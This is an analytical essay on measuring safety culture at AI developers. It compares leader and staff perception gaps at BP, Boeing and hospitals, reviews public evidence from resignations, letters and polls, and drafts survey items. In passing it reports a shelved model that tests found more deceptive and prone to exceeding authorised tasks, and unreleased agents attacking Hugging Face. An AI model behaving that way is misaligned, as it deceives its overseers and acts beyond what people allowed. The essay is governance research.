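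Staff may also generalise from their own unit. At every BP refinery except Cherry Point, workers said they often did not hear about incidents elsewhere on the same site. But generalising this way should lead some teams to overestimate the company's problems and others to underestimate them. Suppose three teams of equal size report problems in 10%, 20% and 30% of their answers, and leaders correctly put the company's average at 20%. The gaps are then −10, 0 and 10 points, which average zero. Generalising from one unit can therefore explain why teams differ from their leaders, but not, by itself, why the gap is positive in nearly every team.

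### When the survey misleads

Leaders have reason to answer questions about management's commitment to safety favourably, because they are rating themselves. Pay may give them another reason, although product safety accounted for only about 4% of Boeing executives' annual bonus for 2022. Some Boeing interviewees said that the company's lawyers had briefed them before they met the panel, and a BP lawyer attended the interviews of senior refinery managers. None of this shows that anyone gave a more favourable answer as a result.

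Hospital managers and nurses disagree most about management's support for safety. If leaders flatter themselves, the gap should be widest on questions about their own conduct, but filtering predicts the same pattern, since staff are least likely to tell leaders what they dislike about them. Comparing leaders' named answers with their anonymous ones is more informative. BP's managers answered anonymously and the gap was still wide, so fear of being identified probably doesn't explain it, though people can deceive themselves in private too.

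Staff can use a safety survey to express a general grievance. Some workers at Texas City and Toledo may have done so, because both had long histories of conflict between managers and the union. At Toledo, 6% of contractors gave a problematic answer about blame, compared with 50% of operators. The contractors may have had no quarrel with management, or they may have seen less of how it handled incidents.

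Leaders and staff may be answering different questions. BP's executives took declining injury rates as a sign that the refineries were safe, but the rates mostly reflected accidents such as falls and were a poor guide to the risk of an explosion. A manager thinking of injuries and an operator thinking of a corroded pipe could give opposite answers about "safety" and both be correct. The word is at least as ambiguous at an AI developer, where it can refer to offensive replies, misuse by criminals, stolen models or loss of human control.

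Small changes in wording can also change whom people have in mind. Across BP's refineries, 38% of contractors said they could not challenge "refinery management" without negative consequences, but only 11% said the same about their supervisor. If a gap exists because leaders and staff interpret a question differently, it should change markedly when the question describes a specific event, and interviews should show that the groups were thinking of different things.

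Finally, a small gap may mean that the critics have already left. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 front-line staff see serious problems, compared with 10% of leaders, a gap of 20 points. If 15 of the critics resign, 15 of the remaining 85 staff see problems (18%), and the gap falls to 8 points although nothing has improved. The gap widens when worried leaders leave. If 4 of 20 leaders see problems and 3 of them resign, the leaders' rate falls from 20% to 6%, which adds 14 points to the gap.

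BP and Boeing both lost many experienced people. BP cut several thousand American jobs after its merger with Amoco and lost several hundred engineers when it outsourced much of its refining technology work. Senior engineers left Boeing or retired during the pandemic. Neither panel found that these people left because of disagreements about safety, so their departures show only how much a workforce can change between surveys.

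### Telling the explanations apart

Several explanations may be true at once, and the checks below can show how much each contributes.

| Explanation | Pattern it predicts | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Bad news gets filtered | Answers improve with each step up the hierarchy | Follow a sample of concerns from the person who raised them to the executives' papers |
| Leaders judge policy, staff judge practice | Agreement that a rule exists, disagreement about whether people follow it | Watch the work, or compare the rule with records of what people did before recent releases |
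| Leaders present themselves favourably | Widest gap on leaders' own conduct | Assign leaders at random to a named or an anonymous survey |
| Leaders know of safeguards that staff do not | Many "don't know" answers from staff | Have an outsider test the safeguard, then describe it to a random half of staff and compare answers |
| Staff see only their own unit | Positive gaps in some teams and negative gaps in others | Ask both groups about the same named unit |
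| The groups read a question differently | The gap changes when the wording becomes specific | Ask people from each group what they had in mind |
| Critics have left | The gap changes after a wave of departures | Compare the earlier answers of people who left with those of people who stayed |

Records of how the company handled concerns can help test more than one of these explanations. Suppose 50 staff say they raised a safety concern in the past year and 20 of them say they never heard back, while leaders believe the company answers nearly everyone. If the records contain all 50 concerns and show no reply to 20, staff are right and the leaders could have known. If the records show a decision on every concern, the company acted but did not tell the people who had spoken up, a failure the FAA panel found at Boeing. If the records contain only 10 concerns, nobody recorded the other 40.

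Records are less useful for settling disagreements about danger. They can show what a test found, but an engineer and an executive may read the same result and still disagree about what the next model will do.

### Why a small gap need not reassure

Leaders and staff may make the same mistake. BP's own investigation of the Texas City explosion, which the Baker Panel quotes, concluded that managers and workers there appeared to routinely tolerate a high level of risk. The panel saw signs of complacency about serious risks at all five refineries, including Cherry Point, where the gaps were small and the answers mostly favourable.

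BP's Whiting refinery in Indiana shows that leaders and staff can share a serious mistake. Only 9% of operators and 5% of operations managers there disagreed that the culture encouraged people to raise process safety concerns. But in March 2006 the panel's consultants found pressure trapped between several rupture disks and the relief valves behind them. A rupture disk is a thin plate that should burst when a vessel's pressure rises too high, and pressure on its far side can stop it from bursting in time. The refinery's logs had recorded excess pressure at seven of eight such points every quarter for two years. The consultants treated the problem as an imminent hazard, and BP quickly corrected it.

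Fear can also hide a gap. Suppose 35% of staff and 15% of leaders see a serious problem, but half of the worried staff give a favourable answer because they do not trust the survey. Only 17.5% of staff then report the problem, and the gap falls from 20 points to 2.5. Workers who distrusted BP's investigations also believed the company could identify anyone who used its hotline. Boeing's staff had similar doubts about its reporting system. If a company's staff felt the same about its surveys, the measured gap could be small because they were afraid to answer truthfully.

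People can be reluctant to give a bad overall rating even when they have complaints. In the Irish intensive care unit that Liston and colleagues studied, nearly everyone rated safety as at least "good", but 17 of the 18 who wrote a comment criticised something or suggested a change. People with complaints are more likely to write comments, so this does not show that most staff were unhappy.

In other cases both groups know about the problem. At Texas City, 50% of operators and 45% of operations managers said that workers sometimes worked around process safety concerns instead of reporting them. The gap was only five points, but about half of each group described a dangerous habit. A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two rates.

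### When leaders are more worried than staff

Texas City's maintenance managers responded more critically to the same statement about working around concerns than the technicians who did the work (61% against 52%). Managers may have seen the combined result of many crews' shortcuts, while each technician knew of only a few. Technicians may also have come to see familiar shortcuts as normal, or have been reluctant to criticise themselves.

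At an AI developer, the meaning of a reversed gap would depend on the subject, and the explanations here are inferred. Leaders could be more worried about the technology because they see results from every project, including models and security incidents that most staff never hear about. They may also have other reasons to emphasise danger, such as wanting regulation that would bind their rivals or wanting investors to think their models are powerful. Staff could be calmer because they understand the models' limits better, because they have grown used to the risk, or because the most worried staff have resigned. A reversed gap on danger would not show that leaders were running the company more cautiously, since they might also have more confidence than staff in its safeguards.

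It would be more troubling if leaders had less confidence than staff in the safeguards, because leaders have the most power to improve them. Budgets and release decisions would show whether they had tried. If they had not, they might have felt unable to slow down while competitors carried on, or they might not have believed their own answers.

Leaders could be more negative than staff about speaking up because they know of complaints that the company handled badly and kept confidential. They may also be afraid to speak up themselves. At BP's refinery in Carson, California, 46% of maintenance managers said they could not challenge refinery management over process safety without negative consequences, as did 45% of technicians. There were fewer than 25 of these managers, but their answers suggest that promotion does not always make people feel safer disagreeing with their superiors. An executive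 at an AI developer may likewise hesitate to contradict the founder.

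## What is known about safety culture inside AI developers?

Public evidence about safety culture at AI developers consists of company policies, leaders' statements, open letters, resignations, three disputed dismissals and a poll that is hard to interpret. None of it is a validated survey comparing leaders with front-line staff, so the size of the perception gap at any frontier AI developer is unknown. The evidence does give some idea of what leaders and staff disagree about.

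### What the European code asks for

The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models are capable enough to pose what it calls systemic risk. A voluntary Code of Practice gives these companies one way to comply. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety and security chapter expected it to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement that accompanies the text in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

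Under Measure 8.3, companies that sign the code promise to promote "a healthy risk culture". The measure gives seven examples of what might indicate one. One example is anonymous surveys showing that staff are comfortable raising concerns about systemic risks, know the channels for doing so and understand the company's safety framework. Others include leaders who explain the framework to staff, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, and internal reporting channels that people use.

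The words "and/or" join the examples, so a company can keep its promise without surveying anyone. If it does run a survey, the measure doesn't require it to compare leaders with staff, reach a minimum response rate or publish the results. Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees. Of its 50 senior leaders, 96% are comfortable raising concerns, compared with 40% of the 50 people who test for dangerous capabilities and 80% of everyone else. The company could truthfully report that 79% of its staff are comfortable raising concerns, without disclosing that most of the testing team are not.

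The code's survey example also leaves out some important subjects, such as whether pressure leads people to cut corners. Operators and managers at BP's Toledo refinery disagreed widely on that question. An AI developer could score well on the three subjects the example does cover even if its engineers skipped checks before every launch, as long as they felt free to complain about it.

### What companies promise in writing

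Most AI developers' safety frameworks contain little about how the company governs risk, including how it maintains its safety culture. Researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. Many of the criteria came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18% overall and 20% for risk governance, the category that includes risk culture, audit and board oversight. Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%.

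Companies could promise much more than they do. A framework that copied the best commitment any of the 12 companies had made on each governance criterion would score 75%. The gap between such a combined framework and the median was wider for governance than for the other three categories, which cover identifying, analysing and treating risks. SaferAI's researchers suggest that developers can borrow governance practices from older industries, but that some methods of analysing AI risk do not exist yet.

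The scores are based on what companies write, so a company that surveys its staff every three months gets no credit if its framework doesn't mention the survey. California law may discourage companies from promising such surveys, even if they run them, because the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, compared eight companies' policies with the EU code in late 2025. The table gives its main findings on risk culture. The policies date from April to September 2025, and the companies may have revised them since.

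| Company | What it had written about raising concerns |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Staff can anonymously report breaches of the framework to the officer responsible for it and to the board. The company prohibits non-disparagement clauses that could discourage people from speaking up about safety. |
| OpenAI | Staff can read summaries of safety test results, within limits of confidentiality. The company tracks and investigates reports of violations. |
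| xAI | Staff can report imminent threats to public safety to government agencies. |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | The frameworks do not mention internal reporting or protection from retaliation. |
| Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Z.ai | The institute found no public framework. |

Google DeepMind and Meta may describe reporting channels in other documents. For the companies that do mention channels, the table does not show whether anyone has used them or what happened to those who did. BP had a confidential hotline, but its refinery workers hardly used it.

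Staff who can read summaries of test results under OpenAI's policy are less likely to misjudge a safeguard just because they don't know how it performed. If leaders and staff read the same summaries and still disagreed about the safeguards, lack of information would be a less plausible explanation.

The institute also recorded, under the heading of culture, that Anthropic has several safety research teams and that Z.ai has 20 to 30 technical safety staff. Staff numbers show that a company spends money on safety, but not whether the people who build and launch its models listen to its safety staff.

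The institute's summary of Measure 8.3 omits only the anonymous surveys from the seven examples. The only staff survey in the institute's comparison appears under transparency, where xAI lists an "employee survey for important future developments of AI" among the information it intends to publish. Going by that description, the survey would cover what employees expect of the technology. It could help show whether leaders and staff disagree about danger, but not whether an engineer would feel able to raise doubts about a model.

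### People who resign

Much of what outsiders know about daily life at AI developers comes from people who leave. In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned as OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems act according to human goals and values. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike, who had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products."

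Tech Brew (2026) counted at least four prominent people who publicly left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in one week of February 2026. Their complaints differed. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, described constant "pressures to set aside what matters most". Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist, left OpenAI because it had introduced advertising to ChatGPT, whose users had confided in it. Anyone using critical resignations to measure concern about severe risks would have to decide whether to count Hitzig's.

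David Robinson's job at OpenAI makes his resignation more informative. In three and a half years there, he helped draft the company's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Few engineers would have seen how the company handled so many models. In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough" and criticised OpenAI for releasing systems and then strengthening the safeguards when problems emerge.

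*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Robinson describing his colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices", but he complained that the company "sprints from one launch to the next". He wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power plants, which use several layers of protection and slow planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. If he is right, a survey that asked OpenAI's staff about their colleagues' commitment to safety could produce excellent scores, much as the survey on Snorre A did before the blowout.

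OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. This contradicts Robinson's conclusion, but his description of the work could still be accurate, because a company that stops when it sees a danger may still move too fast to notice others. For the 12 launches, an investigator could compare the time staff asked for with the time they got, and count the problems OpenAI found only after release.

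Some readers questioned Robinson's motives. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese article by 爱范儿 about the resignation, reports that online commenters demanded that people who leave AI companies on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and have sold. Disclosure would help readers judge what a critic stands to lose, because criticizing the company goes against a shareholder's financial interest, and someone who has sold their shares is freer to be frank. But it would not show whether OpenAI's launches are too hurried.

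The number of resignations is a poor measure of how many employees are worried. For example, two developers might each have 3,000 employees. At the first, 5% of staff have serious concerns, and one in 30 of them resigns publicly. At the second, 30% have serious concerns, but only one in 300 of them resigns publicly because they are more afraid of losing their shares or careers. The first company would have five public resignations and the second would have three, even though the second has six times as many worried employees.

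### Letters from current employees

Open letters are useful alongside resignations because they include people who stay. In June 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They called for "a culture of open criticism" and asked companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks publicly after other processes have failed. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that about half of the signatories were anonymous.

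In July 2026 a much larger group of employees at frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI research. The letter had 1,224 signatories, according to thezvi's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, published the day after the letter. Many gave their names, employers and job titles.

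The contrast doesn't show that employees became less afraid between 2024 and 2026. The 2024 signatories were criticising their employers, while the 2026 signatories were asking a government for help, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed their request. Signing a letter that the chief executive also supports takes little courage. Some people may have felt pressure to sign, although nothing in the letter suggests this.

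The signatures on a staff letter don't show how many employees disagree with it. If 500 people at a company of 5,000 sign, at least 10% are willing to support the text in public, but the share who agree with it could be anywhere from about 10% to nearly everyone. The others may have objected to the proposal, missed the email or disliked signing letters. Comparing two companies by their number of signatories therefore requires knowing how many employees each has and how the letter reached them.

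The 2026 letter is mainly about where AI is heading. It opens by stating that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. The letter is good evidence that many employees take this prospect seriously, and the endorsements suggest that their leaders do too, so the gap between leaders and staff on this subject may be small. The letter provides no evidence about whether a signatory would feel safe telling a manager that next week's launch should be delayed.

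### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers bears more directly on whether people can speak up. *The Wall Street Journal* first reported the dismissal on 1 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) says that a week later the researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to three of the company's safety and advisory bodies.

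OpenAI accused the three of a breach of trust. It said an investigation had found that they violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", but it did not publicly describe the information. Forlini reported that the company also responded to the letter in a memo to employees.

The researchers deny mishandling anything. Korbak said that OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, without giving further details. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter states that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Chan also quotes Balesni as saying he believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests.

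Both sides agree that the dispute is about how the researchers handled information, but they disagree about whether the researchers broke the rules and why the company reacted as it did. 爱范儿 reported that Joshua Achiam, who had left his post as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, accepted that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but argued that the kind of information these three had allegedly mishandled matters a great deal. Passing on the design of an unreleased model is very different from giving an investigator an unflattering log.

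An independent investigator with access to personnel records could test OpenAI's account by checking how the company treated people in sales or engineering who broke the same policy. OpenAI's explanation would be more convincing if it had dismissed them too, and the researchers' explanation would be more convincing if it had usually given them a warning. There may be too few such cases to settle the matter, but the comparison would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

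Measure 8.3 would help little here. One of its examples of a healthy culture is that a company does not retaliate against people who give information about systemic risks to "competent authorities". METR is a private organisation, so OpenAI's conduct might not contradict the wording of that example even if the researchers' account is correct.

The letter also contains some favourable evidence about OpenAI, because it describes a company where people had been used to disagreeing openly about safety. The researchers wrote that colleagues had become afraid to behave in ways that were, "until last week", an integral part of working there. Robinson, writing in the same week, thought the company's culture was broken. These views are compatible, because Robinson was objecting to the pace of work and the researchers to a sudden loss of openness.

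If the researchers are right, the climate changed within days, and a survey from September would have been out of date by mid-October. But they had already left the company when they wrote the letter, so their evidence about staff mood must have come from former colleagues who were still talking to them, and who may have been unusually sympathetic or upset. OpenAI could check whether the climate changed by repeating a survey it had run before the dismissals. If fear of speaking up had risen sharply in the safety teams and hardly at all elsewhere, the dismissals would be the most likely cause.

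### What leaders have said and done

Leaders of the same companies have also warned about the speed of AI development. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman backed the idea. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed laws that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let governments block risky training. He opposes a general pause, but suggested that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

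Such statements are evidence of what leaders think about the technology, but weak evidence of how they run their companies. A chief executive may sincerely want every developer to slow down and also believe that slowing down alone would only give a rival the lead. That executive could campaign for a slower industry while pressing staff to meet every deadline. Engineers would then hear calls for caution in speeches but feel rushed at work, which is one way a gap between leaders and staff can arise.

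Decisions that cost a company money are better evidence of safety culture. In late September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorised.

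OpenAI gave up a launch while its rivals were releasing models every few weeks, so it probably lost something by the decision. The decision also shows that test results reached people who could stop a release, and that this time they did. Engineers learn from cases like this what happens when a safety concern conflicts with a schedule. Those who had raised problems with the model may have become more willing to do so again, although the dismissals became public just days later.

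One cancelled release still does not show how often leaders overruled safety objections. Companies have reason to publicise the models they hold back and to keep quiet about the objections they overrule. If OpenAI's safety staff had objected to two launches in the past year and leaders had stopped one, their objections would appear to carry great weight, but one cancellation after 20 objections would look like a rare exception. Without the number of objections, the decision cannot settle the disagreement between Robinson and the company.

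The public statements suggest that leaders and their critics disagree less about how dangerous the technology is than about whether companies handle it well. Amodei, Altman, Robinson and the 1,224 signatories all want AI development to be more cautious in some respect. But Robinson thinks OpenAI takes too little care, while the company's spokespeople say it holds models back when it needs to. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on people who chose to speak publicly, and most employees did not.

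### A poll in which 82% had stayed silent

A survey can reach people who do not write essays or sign letters, but only if its organisers know whom they are asking. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported on a Movchan Agency poll in which 82% of AI workers said they had stayed quiet about a safety, capability or accuracy concern in an internal meeting because speaking felt professionally risky, and 54% said this had happened more than once. When asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% mentioned fear of losing shares in the company.

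The figure would be alarming if it described frontier developers, but it may not, because "AI workers" can mean programmers who add a chatbot to a shop's website as well as researchers who train the largest models. The fear of losing shares does not narrow this down much, because many small technology companies also pay staff partly in shares. Before applying the figure to OpenAI or Anthropic, a reader would need to know how many respondents worked at companies like them.

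Pollsters also need to check respondents' jobs, especially if they recruit people online and pay them. Suppose 1% of a panel of 10,000 people build AI systems. If all 100 of them take part, and 3% of the other 9,900 falsely claim to qualify, then 297 of the 397 respondents, or about three-quarters, will be people who don't build AI systems.

A poll's sponsor may also have a stake in the result. An organisation that sells advice on reputation or recruitment, for example, could benefit from alarming findings, and so could a campaign for stricter regulation. Either could ask 20 questions and put the most dramatic answer in the headline without falsifying anything. Readers can judge whether this has happened only if they know who paid for the poll and can see the whole questionnaire.

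The question creates further difficulties, even if every respondent was genuine. It combines safety with capability and accuracy, so a person who kept quiet about an exaggerated sales claim would count in the same way as one who kept quiet about a dangerous model. It also asks whether something has ever happened. If a person stays silent in a fraction *p* of the meetings where they have a concern, the chance that they have done so at least once in *n* meetings is

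1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

if each meeting is independent of the others. Someone who stays silent in only one such meeting in 50 has an 82% chance of having done so at least once after 85 meetings. The chance of having done so more than once is 51%, close to the poll's 54%. The results could therefore describe workers who nearly always speak up, and they could equally describe workers who are usually too frightened to.

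For the same reason, the 82% cannot be compared with the one in five health workers in Sexton and colleagues' study who found it difficult to speak up about patient care. The hospital question was about how hard it is to speak up at work, while the 82% includes anyone who ever stayed silent, even once. A question about the most recent concern would be easier to interpret, because a long career would not by itself raise the percentage.

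### A survey of insiders

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns for better protection of AI employees, has designed a survey specifically for employees of frontier developers. It invites staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI to take part. The main questionnaire takes five minutes, an optional extension takes ten, and respondents can also book an interview. The questions cover awareness of concerns that people could raise, barriers to speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and channels for disclosure. An ethics board at Coventry University approved the questions.

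AIWI says it tries to exclude outsiders without asking anyone to prove who they are. It recruits people through routes that give some indication of where they work, asks questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and looks for contradictory answers. These checks should catch careless impostors, but someone who recently left a developer could probably pass them.

Checking who respondents are can conflict with protecting their identities. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but also says it monitors "metadata on survey completion" to detect people who should not be taking the survey. These may be different kinds of data, but a nervous engineer who reads both statements could easily decide not to take part.

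AIWI plans to publish a report that should help show what stops people from raising concerns and which channels they trust. It will be much less useful for measuring a gap between leaders and staff at a particular company, because every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer, and AIWI has said it will not compare or rank companies. If 150 of 200 respondents came from one developer, the combined results would mostly describe that developer, and readers might not know which one it was.

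The survey is also open to anyone eligible who hears about it, so there is no staff list from which to calculate a response rate. Worried employees have more reason than contented ones to spend 15 minutes on a whistleblowing organisation's questionnaire, and executives have little reason to answer it. Its results will therefore probably be more useful for identifying the obstacles people meet when they raise concerns than for estimating how many people meet them.

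## What should a survey of an AI developer ask, and whom?

An AI developer can borrow much of a hospital questionnaire to measure its safety climate, but it has to add questions about releases, safety testing and the models it uses internally. It should invite everyone who works there to take the survey and report the answers of leaders, front-line staff and safety teams separately.

Existing AI questionnaires are less useful as a starting point because they measure other things. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026) develops a scale for organisations that build their work around AI. Its part on open voice and dissent had a reliability of 0.76 among 202 respondents. *Safety First* (2026), a study of whether employees adopt AI tools, measures psychological safety with 11 statements. Both are about people who use AI at work, and someone who feels free to question a chatbot's advice may still be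 afraid to question a model's launch. AIWI does survey staff at frontier developers, but the topics it lists are all about raising concerns and what happens to those concerns, which is only part of safety climate.

Interviews with engineers suggest some of the missing questions. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight people who build, advise on or teach about complex systems. A systems engineer complained that other engineers might not share all the details with a safety team because they thought the systems engineers were not "technical enough". Another interviewee said that colleagues usually left a designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". Eight interviews are too few to show how common such problems are, but a company could easily ask its own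 staff about them.

### Which hospital questions carry over

The table takes the main hospital dimensions in turn. The draft items are proposals, and nobody has validated them.

| Hospital dimension | Does it carry over? | Draft AI item (proposed, not validated) |
|---|---|---|
| Senior managers' engagement | Yes, with small changes | "Senior leaders have an accurate picture of the safety problems my team deals with." |
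| Fear of blame | Yes, almost unchanged | "If I reported a mistake of mine that weakened a safeguard, it would count against me." |
| Resources for safety | Needs new wording | "In the past six months, my team had enough computing power to finish its planned safety tests." |
| Unit norms | Needs new wording | "People on my team finish the required safety tests even when nobody will check." |
| Learning from incidents | Needs new wording | "After the last near miss I know of, we changed how we work." |
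| Pressure to produce | Needs new wording | "In the past six months, my team left out part of a planned safety check to meet a deadline." |
| Unsafe care that staff saw or gave | No close counterpart | None |

A survey should ask about each kind of resource separately. The version of the PSCHO in *Survey on patient safety climate in public hospitals in China* asks about staff, budget and equipment in a single statement, which an engineer with plenty of colleagues but no computing power could not answer sensibly. The European code lists people, money, computing power, and access to information and knowledge as separate resources for managing risk. Four short statements, one for each, would show which resources a team lacks.

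Answers to the item on learning depend on what people count as a near miss. The Future of Life Institute's copy of the code defines it as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. For example, a tester might discover that a model had had access to customers' data for a week without using that access. Staff who know of no near miss need an option to say so, or they will have to guess or choose the neutral answer.

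Pressure to produce should have its own score. The Shanghai survey grouped a statement about managers wanting staff to work faster, even if that meant taking risky shortcuts, with two statements about managers' support for safety. The statement about shortcuts drew 59% problematic answers, compared with 5% and 7% for the other two. It was also only weakly correlated with them, so the researchers deleted it. Cronbach's alpha for the group rose from 0.26 to 0.90, and the rate of problematic answers fell from 24% to 6%. The deletion made statistical sense, but it also removed the worst result from the score. (Some respondents may have misread the statement, which was the only negative one of the three.)

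Other industries ask about commercial pressure directly. The Canada Energy Regulator's *Safety Culture Assessment Guidance*, written for pipeline companies, treats production pressure as one of four threats to safety culture. *Examples of Survey Statements Pertaining to Each Safety Culture Dimension*, from Singapore's aviation authority (CAAS), includes a statement that senior management "adequately balances safety against commercial and operational priorities". Senior leaders who answered it would be judging themselves, and respondents could disagree about what counts as "adequately". A question about whether a team skipped a check is easier to answer accurately and to compare with records.

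Hospital survey questions about unsafe care have no close counterpart at an AI developer because engineers seldom see the people a model harms. In Shanghai, 39% of respondents said they had seen a colleague do something unsafe for a patient in the past year. The SAQ statement "I would feel safe being treated here as a patient", listed in *Hospital work environments affect the patient safety climate*, is more personal. The same wording would not work for engineers, who may be safe using a model that would help somebody else build a weapon. A developer could instead ask whether staff would be comfortable if a rival released the same model on the same evidence. Loyal employees might then find it easier to criticise a release, but their answers could also reflect how much they distrust the rival.

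### What hospital surveys leave out

A survey of an AI developer should also ask what happens when a safety finding threatens a release, whether evaluators can do their work properly, how strictly the company checks models for internal use, and whether staff understand its safety framework. These items are also unvalidated proposals.

| Subject | Draft AI item (proposed, not validated) | Who should answer |
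|---|---|---|
| Power to delay a release | "Two days before a launch, a test shows that an important safeguard often fails. What would the company most likely do?" | Everyone |
| Evaluators' time | "I had enough time to finish the planned tests on the last model I evaluated." | Safety evaluators |
| Evaluators' access | "I was able to test the final version of the last model I evaluated." | Safety evaluators |
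| Internal use | "The last time my team began using an unreleased model, the required safety checks were already complete." | Staff who use unreleased models |
| Safety framework | "A model reaches the highest risk level in our framework during training. What must happen next?" | Everyone |

The question about a launch describes an imaginary case because few employees will have seen a real one. Respondents could choose between a delay, a launch with restrictions, a launch as planned and "don't know". Kroll and colleagues describe culture as a "permitting frame", which can allow a junior operator to override a senior one but does not itself perform the safety action. The answers would show whether staff believe they have that permission, but not what the company would do. This is one reason the Canada Energy Regulator recommends using at least three methods, such as a survey, interviews and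 a review of documents.

A survey should ask about internal use separately because a model can cause harm before the public has access to it. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported a debate at both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and noted that unreleased models were responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The European code requires a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market, and lighter tests throughout its development. A company could therefore comply and still let staff use a model for some time before its full assessment.

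The code's example of a staff survey covers whether people understand the framework. Asking them directly would mainly measure their confidence, and someone who has misunderstood the framework may still be confident. A question with a right answer, such as what the next step should be in a given situation, avoids this problem, although each company would have to write its own because frameworks differ. If 90% of staff say they understand the framework but only 50% choose the correct next step, the company knows it has to explain the framework better.

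### Keep experience apart from opinions about AI

A survey should not combine what happened to people at work with their opinions about the long-term dangers of AI. Consider two statements:

- "Advanced AI could cause a global catastrophe within the next 20 years."
- "In the past six months, I had a safety concern about our work and kept it to myself."

A careless analyst might count agreement with either statement as a problematic response and average the two. The table shows the results for two imaginary companies.

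| Share who agree | Worried staff who speak up | Calm staff who keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| AI could cause a catastrophe | 70% | 10% |
| I kept a safety concern to myself | 4% | 40% |
| Average | 37% | 25% |

A company where people speak up can appear less safe only because its staff are more worried about the technology. Its average survey score would get even worse if it hired more people who took the danger seriously, and would improve if it hired people who had never thought about catastrophic risk.

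Public evidence about AI developers often mixes these subjects. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that key employees who had stayed at Anthropic openly agreed that the AI race could end in disaster. Their statements show how they see the race, but are little evidence of whether an engineer there can delay a launch. Their speaking publicly even suggests that they felt free to discuss this particular subject. In the poll that Mousicos described, 82% of AI workers had kept quiet about a concern, and 72% would support some form of pause on AI capabilities. The 72% figure would not be evidence of a poor safety climate even if everyone in the poll worked at a frontier developer.

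Ratings of company policies can also fail to separate surveys about safety at work from surveys about other topics. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 50% for risk culture and commended its framework for mentioning employee surveys, although these collect forecasts of AI progress and don't cover safety at work.

Opinions about AI are still worth collecting in a separate section, preferably at the end so they do not influence answers about work. They can help explain disagreements about safeguards, since people who expect more dangerous models may want stronger protection. The SAQ is a partial precedent because it scores stress recognition separately from safety climate. Sexton and colleagues report that staff in intensive care units with high stress recognition made more recommendations about staffing. People who recognise a danger may ask for more protection even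 when their unit is no worse than others.

Questions about experience also need care. "In the past six months, did you withhold a safety concern?" misses an important fact, which is how many people had a concern to withhold. Suppose two teams have 100 members each:

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Had a safety concern | 50 | 10 |
| Kept it to themselves | 10 | 8 |
| Share of the whole team | 10% | 8% |
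| Share of those with a concern | 20% | 80% |

Team B looks slightly better when the measure is a share of the whole team, even though most of its members who had a concern said nothing. The questionnaire should therefore ask first whether the person had a concern, then whether they raised the most recent one with someone who could act on it, and finally what happened.

### Who counts as front-line staff

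Hospitals can define front-line staff by their contact with patients. Zhou and colleagues, for example, counted employees as front-line if they dealt directly with patients and were not managers. Few people at an AI developer meet the users of its models, so its front-line staff have to be defined by the work they do. A person is front-line if their work could cause harm, or fail to prevent it, and they do not manage other people. Directing AI agents does not count as managing people.

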